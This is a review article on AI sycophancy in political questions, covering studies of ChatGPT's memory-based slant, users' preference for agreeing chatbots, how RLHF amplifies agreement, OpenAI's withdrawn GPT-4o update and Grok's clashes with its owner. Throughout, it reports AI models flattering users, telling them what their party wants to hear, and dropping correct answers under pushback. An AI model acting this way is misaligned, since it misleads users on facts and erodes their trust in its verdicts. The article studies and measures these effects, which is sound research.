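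Most people don't state their politics before asking a question, but a chatbot may be able to guess them from what it remembers of earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested this at Princeton with 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the midterms. The study ran the same election questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models from different companies then rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), without being told whether memory was on.

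With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what it emphasised. These results are preliminary, and many of the questions were about candidates and policies, not whether a claim was true.

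The average shift is tiny, but some answers changed much more. One Democrat asked whom to vote for in Michigan's Senate race and said that protecting democracy mattered most. The answer scored 0 with memory off, but with memory on it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. In ordinary use, this voter would have seen only the second answer and might well have assumed that everyone gets the same one.

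## How agreement changes the way users rate an AI

The Michigan voter who was recommended the Democratic candidate by ChatGPT probably saw nothing wrong with the answer. People notice bias most easily when it goes against their own views, so an AI that favors each user's views could seem neutral to all of them.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people that support this. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the set-up. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. Three versions discussed gun control. The researchers told one to validate the participant's views, told another to question them and suggest other perspectives, and gave the third no special instructions. A fourth version discussed cats and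 dogs, for comparison. The second experiment used GPT-5 to discuss abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and the third added Claude and Gemini.

Participants preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose to talk to them. They also thought the agreeing chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeing ones were highly biased. Both had instructions to respond to the user's views in a particular way, so people who judged bias only by balance should have called both biased.

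This casts doubt on the idea that an AI's apparent neutrality makes unwelcome verdicts easier to accept. A user may think a chatbot is impartial at first and change their mind as soon as it disagrees with them. Vallone and colleagues suspected that people would treat referees the same way. This may happen only when people have firm opinions. In two of Costello's experiments on conspiracy theories, participants who started out unsure thought chatbots that promoted a theory were about as unbiased as chatbots that debunked it.

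### Facts change minds and validation pleases

The agreeing and disagreeing chatbots changed participants' attitudes by almost the same amount, although participants considered one of them heavily biased. In the September 2025 version of their preprint, Rathje and colleagues report that agreeing chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeing ones made them less extreme and less certain. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points after a conversation with the agreeing chatbot, and fell by 2.28 points, relative to the comparison group, after one with the disagreeing chatbot.

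These shifts are small and concern attitudes to policy, not beliefs about facts. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, summarise the preprint more cautiously, saying such chatbots "sometimes" shift attitudes. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested which part of sycophancy was responsible for its effects. The chatbots either agreed or disagreed with users, and either gave facts or didn't. People who talked to an agreeing chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Users' enjoyment depended mainly on whether the chatbot validated them.

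This helps explain how people can accept a verdict but still dislike the chatbot that gave it. A chatbot that corrects a false belief gives the user new facts but little validation, so the user may learn something without enjoying the conversation.

### How selected evidence misleads a careful reasoner

One-sided facts can make people overconfident even if they have no wish to be right. Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* for a user who follows Bayes' rule but doesn't realise that the chatbot is choosing evidence to fit what the user said.

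Suppose a Republican voter suspects that a fact-checker picks on Republicans. The voter thinks it equally likely that 80% or 50% of the claims the fact-checker labels false come from Republicans. The true figure is 50%. (These numbers are invented.) The voter mentions the suspicion to a chatbot and asks for ten examples.

An unbiased chatbot would pick examples at random, so about five would come from Republicans. The voter's belief in the suspicion should then fall from 50% to 10%. A sycophantic chatbot would pick examples as if the suspicion were true, so about eight would come from Republicans. The voter's belief should then be:

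0.8⁸ × 0.2² / (0.8⁸ × 0.2² + 0.5¹⁰) = 87%

Twenty examples chosen the same way would raise it to 98%. Every example could be real, and the voter could do the arithmetic perfectly. The voter's only mistake is assuming that the chatbot chose the examples fairly. A voter who knew how the chatbot had chosen them would learn nothing from the examples and should stay at 50%.

Batista and Griffiths also calculate that a sycophantic chatbot leaves a group's average belief unchanged if users mention each explanation in proportion to how likely they think it is. Each user becomes surer of the explanation they already suspected, whether bias or fairness, but the group gets no closer to the truth. With unbiased evidence, all of them would eventually settle on the right explanation, provided they had considered it.

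To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a game with GPT-5.1. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then saw another sequence that followed the rule. If someone had guessed "numbers that go up by two", 8-10-12 would fit the guess and 2-8-14 would contradict it.

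| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without instructions, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as when it deliberately confirmed people's guesses. A fifth version was instructed to praise participants but not told how to choose sequences, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule.

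The most reliable comparison is between random sequences and the uninstructed chatbot, because the difference in discovery rates between fitting and contradicting sequences could be due to chance. The changes in confidence are less certain, since 16.1% of people who saw random sequences never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Batista and Griffiths warn that a number puzzle has low stakes and that the effect on political beliefs could be weaker or stronger.

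A user who has become overconfident in this way also has more reason to trust a chatbot that agrees with them, because a Bayesian reasoner judges a source more reliable when it matches what they already believe. One-sided evidence could therefore raise a chatbot's ratings even among people who dislike flattery.

### Taking sides in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues measured how much agreement improves users' ratings of an AI. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 describes three experiments with 2,405 people, all three about personal conflicts.

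In the first two experiments, participants imagined being someone who had described a dispute on Reddit. Other Reddit users had decided that this person was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the person. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the person's actions. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after approval than after disapproval, on seven-point scales.

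| | First imagined conflict experiment | Second imagined conflict experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
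| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the approving replies about 9–15% higher for quality, trusted the adviser 6–9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return. In the imagined conflicts, approval affected how people judged their own behaviour more than how they judged the adviser.

Participants were less sure they had been right and more willing to make amends when the AI disapproved of their actions than when it approved, but they also thought less of its advice. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received approval.

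In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had, although AI had written all of them. Participants who thought a human had written the reply rated it higher for quality and trust, and were more willing to return. But approving replies swayed participants about equally whether they thought a human or an AI had written them.

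Approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective, making them surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models just repeated the user's own view. This could mean that apparent neutrality makes flattery more persuasive. However, people could judge the adviser's objectivity only after reading its reply, so some may have called it objective because the reply had already convinced them.

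A quarrel with a friend, unlike a disputed claim about insurance premiums, usually has no answer that anyone can look up. People may also mind being told that they behaved badly more than being told that they have a fact wrong. These experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much a factual verdict of "false" would lower ratings.

Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition, because they found that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. They compared approval only with disapproval, so the 9–15% difference in quality ratings could be a reward for agreeing, a penalty for disagreeing, or some of each.

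### A penalty for disagreeing

Naveed and Fain offer some evidence that users penalize disagreement more than they reward extra agreement. On five-point scales, people who discussed policy with an ordinary version of the model, given no special instructions, rated it an average of 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust. The version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement averaged 3.76 and 3.73. Users rated the two versions told to be sycophantic no higher than the ordinary one.

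But the ordinary version already tended to agree with users. In one test with two possible answers, it chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version. An AI that ignored the user's view should match it about half the time. Users may therefore have rated the ordinary version well partly because it agreed with them.

Naveed and Fain also had a simulated user repeatedly press each version to accept wrong answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version ended up with 81.9% of its answers right, the ordinary version with 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version with 8.7%. The people who rated the versions never saw these answers, so they didn't knowingly choose a less accurate model. They may also have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone, which its instructions affected along with how often it agreed.

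Cheng and colleagues separated tone from agreement in their first experiment by making some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how people judged the conflict and little effect on how they rated the adviser. At least in that setting, disapproval lowered ratings by itself.

### Accepting the verdict and marking down its source

In Naveed and Fain's study, the accuracy-first version of the model was the least popular, but it changed people's opinions about as often as the other versions. It may also have made more people doubt themselves. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with it and 3.6% of those with the ordinary version, although the overall evidence for differences in confidence was weaker after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

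Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, found a clearer advantage for disagreement. Opinions changed in 59% of cases after people talked to a chatbot that opposed their view, compared with 33% after one that supported it and 31% after a balanced one. This shows that people don't simply ignore opposition, but not that they find it more convincing, because a chatbot that opposes someone has more room to change their opinion.

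Ratings and beliefs can diverge because different things affect them. A user who rates a conversation may be thinking about how pleasant it was, whether the chatbot treated them with respect, and whether they would use it again. An unwelcome fact can still make that user less sure of what they believed, as happened to Kunda's coffee drinkers.

Low ratings could still do harm if they drive users away. But Cheng and colleagues measured only people's stated intention to return, so it is unclear how many users actually leave a chatbot that contradicts them.

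### How much agreement users want

Users don't always want more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one, or decided without a chatbot.

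The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that it would push them further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices together less, but it didn't push them apart either.

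Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some sycophancy and allow for it, like the Republican voter who knows that the chatbot picks examples to please, but still learn from what the chatbot tells them. The effect was larger among people who used AI at least once a week, which supports this explanation. They found no sign that flattery made critical information easier to accept. This fits the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, where facts and validation had separate effects.

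Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though that difference was only marginally significant. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that existing models may already agree with users about as much as users want.

Obvious flattery may put people off. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and somebody else. The ratings separated sycophancy into uncritical agreement, excitement and obsequiousness, which includes excessive flattery and eagerness to please. Readers tended to like chatbots that seemed excited and dislike obsequious ones, while uncritical agreement had mixed associations. They may have spotted flattery more easily because it was aimed at someone else.

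*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who complained that ChatGPT's feedback became meaningless because it would validate any position. Others welcomed the validation and felt that it had helped them.

None of this shows that people enjoy being contradicted. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with a very agreeable one, and neither had instructions to disagree. Most of their tasks were economic decisions in which participants had little personal stake beyond the money. Someone irritated by constant praise might still resent a chatbot that rejected their views on abortion.

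The strongest contrary evidence comes from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, who instructed models to be neutral and found that Americans preferred the resulting answers. But those answers were mostly about questions of value, where a model can avoid telling anyone they are wrong. Some readers may even take a neutral answer as support, as they did with the neutral replies that Cheng and colleagues tested.

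## How users' ratings push models toward agreement in training

Users tend to rate an AI higher when it agrees with them, even if hearing its objections would have changed their minds. Companies train models on these ratings, so users who mark down a correct but unwelcome verdict can make the next version less likely to give one.

### From a choice between answers to a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and trains it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). The model then writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely (reinforcement learning).

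Preference training bases those scores on people's choices. In the usual method, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. The most common formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(raters pick A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers, and the probability that raters pick A depends only on the difference between them. If raters pick A 60% of the time, r_A must exceed r_B by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

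Finally, developers train the chatbot to write answers that get high rewards. They usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because otherwise the chatbot could end up writing strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this trade-off mathematically. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The aim is to maximise:

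average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β is the strength of the penalty. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this strength.) In the best solution, each answer's probability is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

### How a mild preference grows

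Suppose the claim about insurance premiums is false, but before preference training, a chatbot has a 10% chance of telling Democratic voters that it is true. Raters pick the agreeing answer over the correction 60% of the time, so the agreeing answer's reward is 0.405 higher. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.405/β).

The odds that the chatbot wrongly agrees start at 1 to 9. At β = 0.5, training multiplies these odds by 2.25, which makes them 1 to 4, so the chatbot wrongly agrees 20% of the time. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the starting odds by about 58, so the chatbot wrongly agrees about 86% of the time.

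| Wrong agreement before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

Raters preferred agreement to correction in 60% of comparisons. With a penalty weight of β = 1, a model that starts out equally likely to agree with users or correct them learns to agree 60% of the time. A weaker penalty pushes agreement well above that rate, and at β = 0.1 the model almost never corrects users.

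Shapira and colleagues prove that the effect shrinks when the starting model is confident of its answer, as the first row illustrates. Users are therefore most likely to get a flattering verdict on claims the model was already unsure about.

The calculation assumes that the rewards match raters' choices exactly and that training finds the best solution. Its least realistic assumption is that agreeing answers are all as good as one another, and that corrections are too. Suppose that nine corrections in ten still lose to the agreeing answer 60% of the time, but the tenth is so clear that raters pick it 99% of the time. Raters would prefer the agreeing answer in 54% of all comparisons, yet training would make wrong agreement rarer because the clearest corrections earn very high rewards. Shapira and colleagues point out that the reverse can also happen when a few agreeing answers earn extreme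 rewards.

A reward for accuracy can cancel the push toward agreement. Suppose a second signal, perhaps from professional fact-checkers, adds 0.405 more reward for the correct verdict than for the wrong one. When the voter is wrong, the two rewards cancel, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0) = 1, and wrong agreement stays at 10%. An accuracy reward twice as large would cut it to about 5% at β = 0.5 and 0.2% at β = 0.1. When the voter is right, both rewards are higher for agreement.

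Raters can supply this second reward themselves if they know which answer is correct, but those who can't check the claim have to judge by tone, detail and their own opinions.

### Raters from two parties

Now suppose that half the raters are Democrats and half are Republicans, and each picks the verdict that suits their party 60% of the time. If the prompt contains only the claim about premiums, the reward model has no information about the rater's party. Overall, raters pick each verdict half the time, so the two verdicts get the same reward and the chatbot's error rate stays at 10%.

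The result changes if the prompt reveals the user's party. The chatbot's reward is then 0.405 higher for telling Democrats that the claim is true, and 0.405 higher for telling Republicans that it is false. At β = 0.1, it wrongly says "true" to Democrats 86% of the time and to Republicans 0.2% of the time. When a false claim flatters Republicans instead, they get the wrong answer 86% of the time. Someone who tested the chatbot without mentioning a party would still find an error rate of 10%.

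Even a hint of the user's politics can be enough to push a model toward agreement. If something in the prompt makes it 75% likely that the user is a Democrat, raters who see such prompts will prefer "true" 55% of the time. At β = 0.1, training on those preferences would raise the rate of wrong agreement from 10% to 45%.

Shapira and colleagues describe the bias as a preference for whatever view the prompt expresses. That preference can favor both sides of an issue at once, so recruiting raters from both parties doesn't solve the problem.

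When the chatbot can't tell which side the user is on, hedging may earn it better ratings. Naveed and Fain's participants seemed to penalise disagreement more than they rewarded extra agreement. If, for example, partisans picked a welcome verdict over a mixed answer 55% of the time, but picked the mixed answer over an unwelcome verdict 70% of the time, the mixed answer would beat either verdict in 57.5% of comparisons. A chatbot that hedged 10% of the time before training would then hedge 17% of the time at β = 0.5 and about 70% at β = 0.1. It would not seem partisan, but it would rarely tell users that the claim is false.

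### Do raters prefer agreement?

The 60% in these examples is invented. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure raters' preference for agreement in real training data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset published by Anthropic, which makes Claude, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices when the others stayed the same.

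Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. If raters preferred the answer that wrongly agreed with the user 56% of the time, rather than 60%, training would still raise the rate of wrong agreement from 10% to 15% at β = 0.5, and to 55% at β = 0.1.

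Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that supported the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. These raters didn't hold the misconceptions, so users who did might have preferred the corrections less often.

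Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta have since compared three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They had a language model grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The percentages below exclude pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable.

| Dataset | Who chose between the answers | How often the more agreeable answer won |
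|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crdworkers who imagined they had written the prompt | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 59% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 52% |

Two of these figures are close to 60%, but much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer won more often than the less agreeable one, by about 14 percentage points in the first two datasets and 4 in the third. When users made invalid claims about morals and relationships, the margin was 23 points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in HH-RLHF, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answers.

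Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. They add that a reward model could still learn the wrong thing from good data. If raters mostly reward agreement with users who are right, the reward model may learn to reward agreement in general.

The large margin in Chatbot Arena fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that ratings are more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. A user who holds a false belief may choose the answer that agrees with it, whereas an independent rater often has no stake in the belief. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, including the topics people asked about. If the conjecture is right, ratings from a chatbot's own users are riskier training data than ratings from hired raters.

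### What training does with the preference

Reward models can exaggerate raters' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on the same data and found that such models often rely too heavily on biases in their training data.

To test whether rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took quiz questions and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, while the rewards favoured accuracy on the rest.

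Shapira and colleagues then tested whether this difference predicted behaviour. They had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, which imitates the effect of training without changing the model. With more answers to choose from, the model agreed with mistaken users more often on prompts where rewards favoured agreement, and less often on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the corresponding model with only supervised fine-tuning.

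Sharma and colleagues found a less consistent pattern in Claude 2. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to praise arguments that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes less often. The optimisation method evidently matters as well as the raters' preferences.

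Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be the only cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for other causes by giving multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training. They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins.

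One kind of agreement is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model did this, and a claim from a professor usually had more influence than one from an unreliable stranger. Another is giving up a correct answer when the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, but later versions often gave in, starting as early as supervised fine-tuning. Preference training reduced this tendency in the Tülu 3 family of models, while in the OLMo 2 family it grew at every stage of training.

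These were mostly small models that answered without reasoning first, so large commercial chatbots may behave differently. Still, a company that removed all bias from its ratings could end up with a chatbot that gives in to users.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using AI judges with written instructions to reward values such as supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" told the judge to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers chose 20 values that were likely to cause trouble. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to promote these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress them. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and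 others reduced it.

### Answers that follow the user's politics

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, tested a case close to the partisan example above. They trained two copies of each model on simulated feedback based on American opinion surveys. The simulated raters were 90% Democrats for one copy and 90% Republicans for the other. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies chose different answers 12–41% of the time, depending on the model. On average, the differences followed the raters' politics.

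Two copies of a small model disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience, but on only 3.8% when both learned from the same mixed population, which is the cancellation the arithmetic predicts.

Törnberg and colleagues next trained single models on balanced feedback in which every prompt named the user's party. Mistral-7B learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19–24% of new questions, while a small Qwen model did so for only 3–4%. Each model was trained only once, and the simulated raters always preferred the answer most popular in their party, which makes them far more predictable than people.

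Released models also tailor their answers. For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the same questions with and without an opening such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view". The table covers the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagreed most.

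| Who is asking | Answers closer to Democrats' than Republicans' |
|---|---|
| No identity given | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

(Each range runs from the lowest of the six models to the highest.)

The shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left on Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, which compares whole distributions of answers. This may be partly because the answers already leaned left and had little room to move further. The models may also have treated the usual survey prompt as coming from a liberal. When the researchers asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic one 75% of the time, even when nobody had stated an identity.

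"As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can also sound like a request for a conservative's view. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. They argue that it can't explain all of it, partly because the models that leaned furthest left shifted most to the right. This evidence is weak because it comes from only six models, and the most left-leaning ones had the most room to shift right.

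The study doesn't show why the models tailor their answers. Preference training is one possible cause, but a base model could also have learned from ordinary text that conservatives tend to get conservative replies. Also, the questions were about opinions, and a model that adapts its view of gun policy to the user might still give everyone the same verdict on a factual claim.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effects of users' identities and opinions separately in 13 models on 450 political dilemmas. A description of the user's political type shifted every model's answers, even when the user expressed no opinion. But the models that shifted most with the user's identity tended to shift least with a stated opinion (a correlation of −0.76). If training simply taught models to agree with users, the two shifts should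 have been positively correlated.

Answers that followed only the user's identity were also harder to recognise as biased. AI judges found that 38% of answers treated one position as the only defensible one when the user had stated an opinion, 30% when the model knew only the user's identity, and 18% when it knew neither. Users may give high ratings to answers that follow their identity without noticing the slant.

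Bhattacharjee and colleagues address verdicts more directly, because they checked whether each claim deserved agreement. They put a short profile of a fictional user before a claim written for that user. Across 14 models, this raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect.

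### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had already said that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

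A modest change in the balance between rewards could have such an effect. Suppose that the main reward gives wrong agreement 0.4 less than a correction, while users' thumbs give it 0.8 more. If thumbs make up 10% of the total reward, wrong agreement loses 0.28 overall. If they make up 40%, it gains 0.08. At β = 0.1, a chatbot that starts out wrongly agreeing 10% of the time would end up below 1% in the first case and at 20% in the second. (OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.)

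The same preference also got the update through testing. A small group of users tried it before release and seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released it based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. A company that both trains and tests a model on users' approval can easily miss the harm, because a sycophantic model scores well in training and in testing.

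### Where the evidence stops

The GPT-4o case is the best evidence that users' reactions can affect a chatbot that millions of people use. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't report what would have happened without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The complaints were also mostly about flattery and emotional support, so the case doesn't show that GPT-4o became more likely to confirm false political claims.

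Experiments support each step from ratings to behaviour separately. People rate agreeable answers higher in surveys, some training data contains the same preference, some reward models learn it, and optimising for those rewards can make a model more sycophantic. None of the studies described here traced real users' reactions to political verdicts through to the answers of a released model, so the claim that this happens in commercial chatbots is a reasonable inference.

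The first step in this argument may be the weakest, because survey ratings and training data come from different situations. Everyone in an experiment rates the chatbot because the researchers ask them to, whereas most of the feedback in an app comes from users who choose to rate a response. If people do this mainly when they are annoyed, training will penalize unwelcome verdicts more than surveys suggest, but if annoyed users close the app instead, the reward model may never be trained on their displeasure.

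### When the owner dislikes the verdict

A chatbot's owner can also put pressure on it. In June 2025, a user on X asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. According to The Independent, Grok replied that right-wing political violence had been "more frequent and deadly". Gizmodo reported that it also said left-wing violence was rising and that biases in reporting might affect the comparison. Elon Musk, Grok's owner, called the answer a "major fail" and "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and wrote that he was working on it.

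Grok contradicted Musk more directly that month, after a gunman killed the Minnesota politician Melissa Hortman and her husband. Fast Company (2025) reports that he cited the attack as proof that the far left was "murderously violent", and that Grok told users the evidence didn't support his claim.

The evidence favored Grok. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) says that right-wing political violence has been more frequent and deadly since at least 2001. It also reports that Musk vowed to have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge".

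Musk announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok. Within days, the chatbot was praising Hitler and xAI temporarily took it offline, as PolitiFact reported. PolitiFact attributes Grok's repeated scandals to its training material and instructions. An owner can change both without collecting any user ratings, and much faster than thousands of small user preferences could.

It is unclear whether the July changes affected Grok's verdicts on political violence. In the later blind test that Hall describes, people still rated Grok's answers as further left than any other model's, so Grok did not obviously agree with Musk, despite his promises.

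## Ways to keep verdicts accurate when users dislike them

A claim's truth doesn't depend on who asks about it, so a developer can test whether a chatbot flatters its users by posing as different users, asking about the same claim, and comparing the verdicts.

### Asking the same question as different people

Suppose a tester picks 100 false claims, half flattering to Democrats and half to Republicans, and asks about each one twice, once as a Democrat and once as a Republican. Accuracy is the share of the 200 answers that correctly say "false". Consistency is the share of the 100 claims that get the same verdict both times. Four invented chatbots might score like this:

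| Chatbot | Right | Wrong | Mixed | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the same mistakes for everyone | 90% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Sometimes flatters the person asking | 90% | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Always sides with Democrats | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Always hedges | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The first two are equally accurate, but the second gives 20 claims a verdict that depends on who is asking, and only the consistency score reflects this. The last two are perfectly consistent, although one is biased and the other is useless. An owner who slanted a chatbot toward one party would lower its accuracy without affecting its consistency, so a tester needs both scores.

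A test should include true claims as well as false ones, or a chatbot that called everything false would score perfectly. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) describes a design in which users express no belief, a wrong belief or a correct one. Including correct beliefs lets the researchers check whether telling a model not to flatter users makes it reject what they get right. The researchers also count uncertain answers in the total, so a model can't raise its accuracy by refusing to commit.

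Testers shouldn't treat a user with no stated politics as neutral. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe such a user, 94% of the answers mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. Comparing the two partisan users directly is safer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote the claim for one user and also tested it with the profile of someone as different as possible, which showed whether any profile would change the answer or only a matching one.

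Changing a verdict is reasonable when a user brings good evidence. *Pander Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how far models defer to users' beliefs, uses a separate AI judge to decide whether the user offered anything new, credible and meaningful.

A thorough test would vary the user's party, stated beliefs and the model's memories of the user separately, because varying party alone would miss other things that lower accuracy. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), users' stated opinions lowered models' accuracy on philosophy questions with known answers by an average of 14 percentage points. The drop was similar, at 15 points, when personal information about the user was added. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models tested were less accurate when a misleading memory about the user came before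 a factual question.

### Changing what training rewards

Tests can detect flattery, but removing it probably requires changes to training. One option is to reward accuracy separately from users' satisfaction. This can cancel raters' preference for agreement, as in the earlier arithmetic, but developers also have to decide how much to reward a mixed answer.

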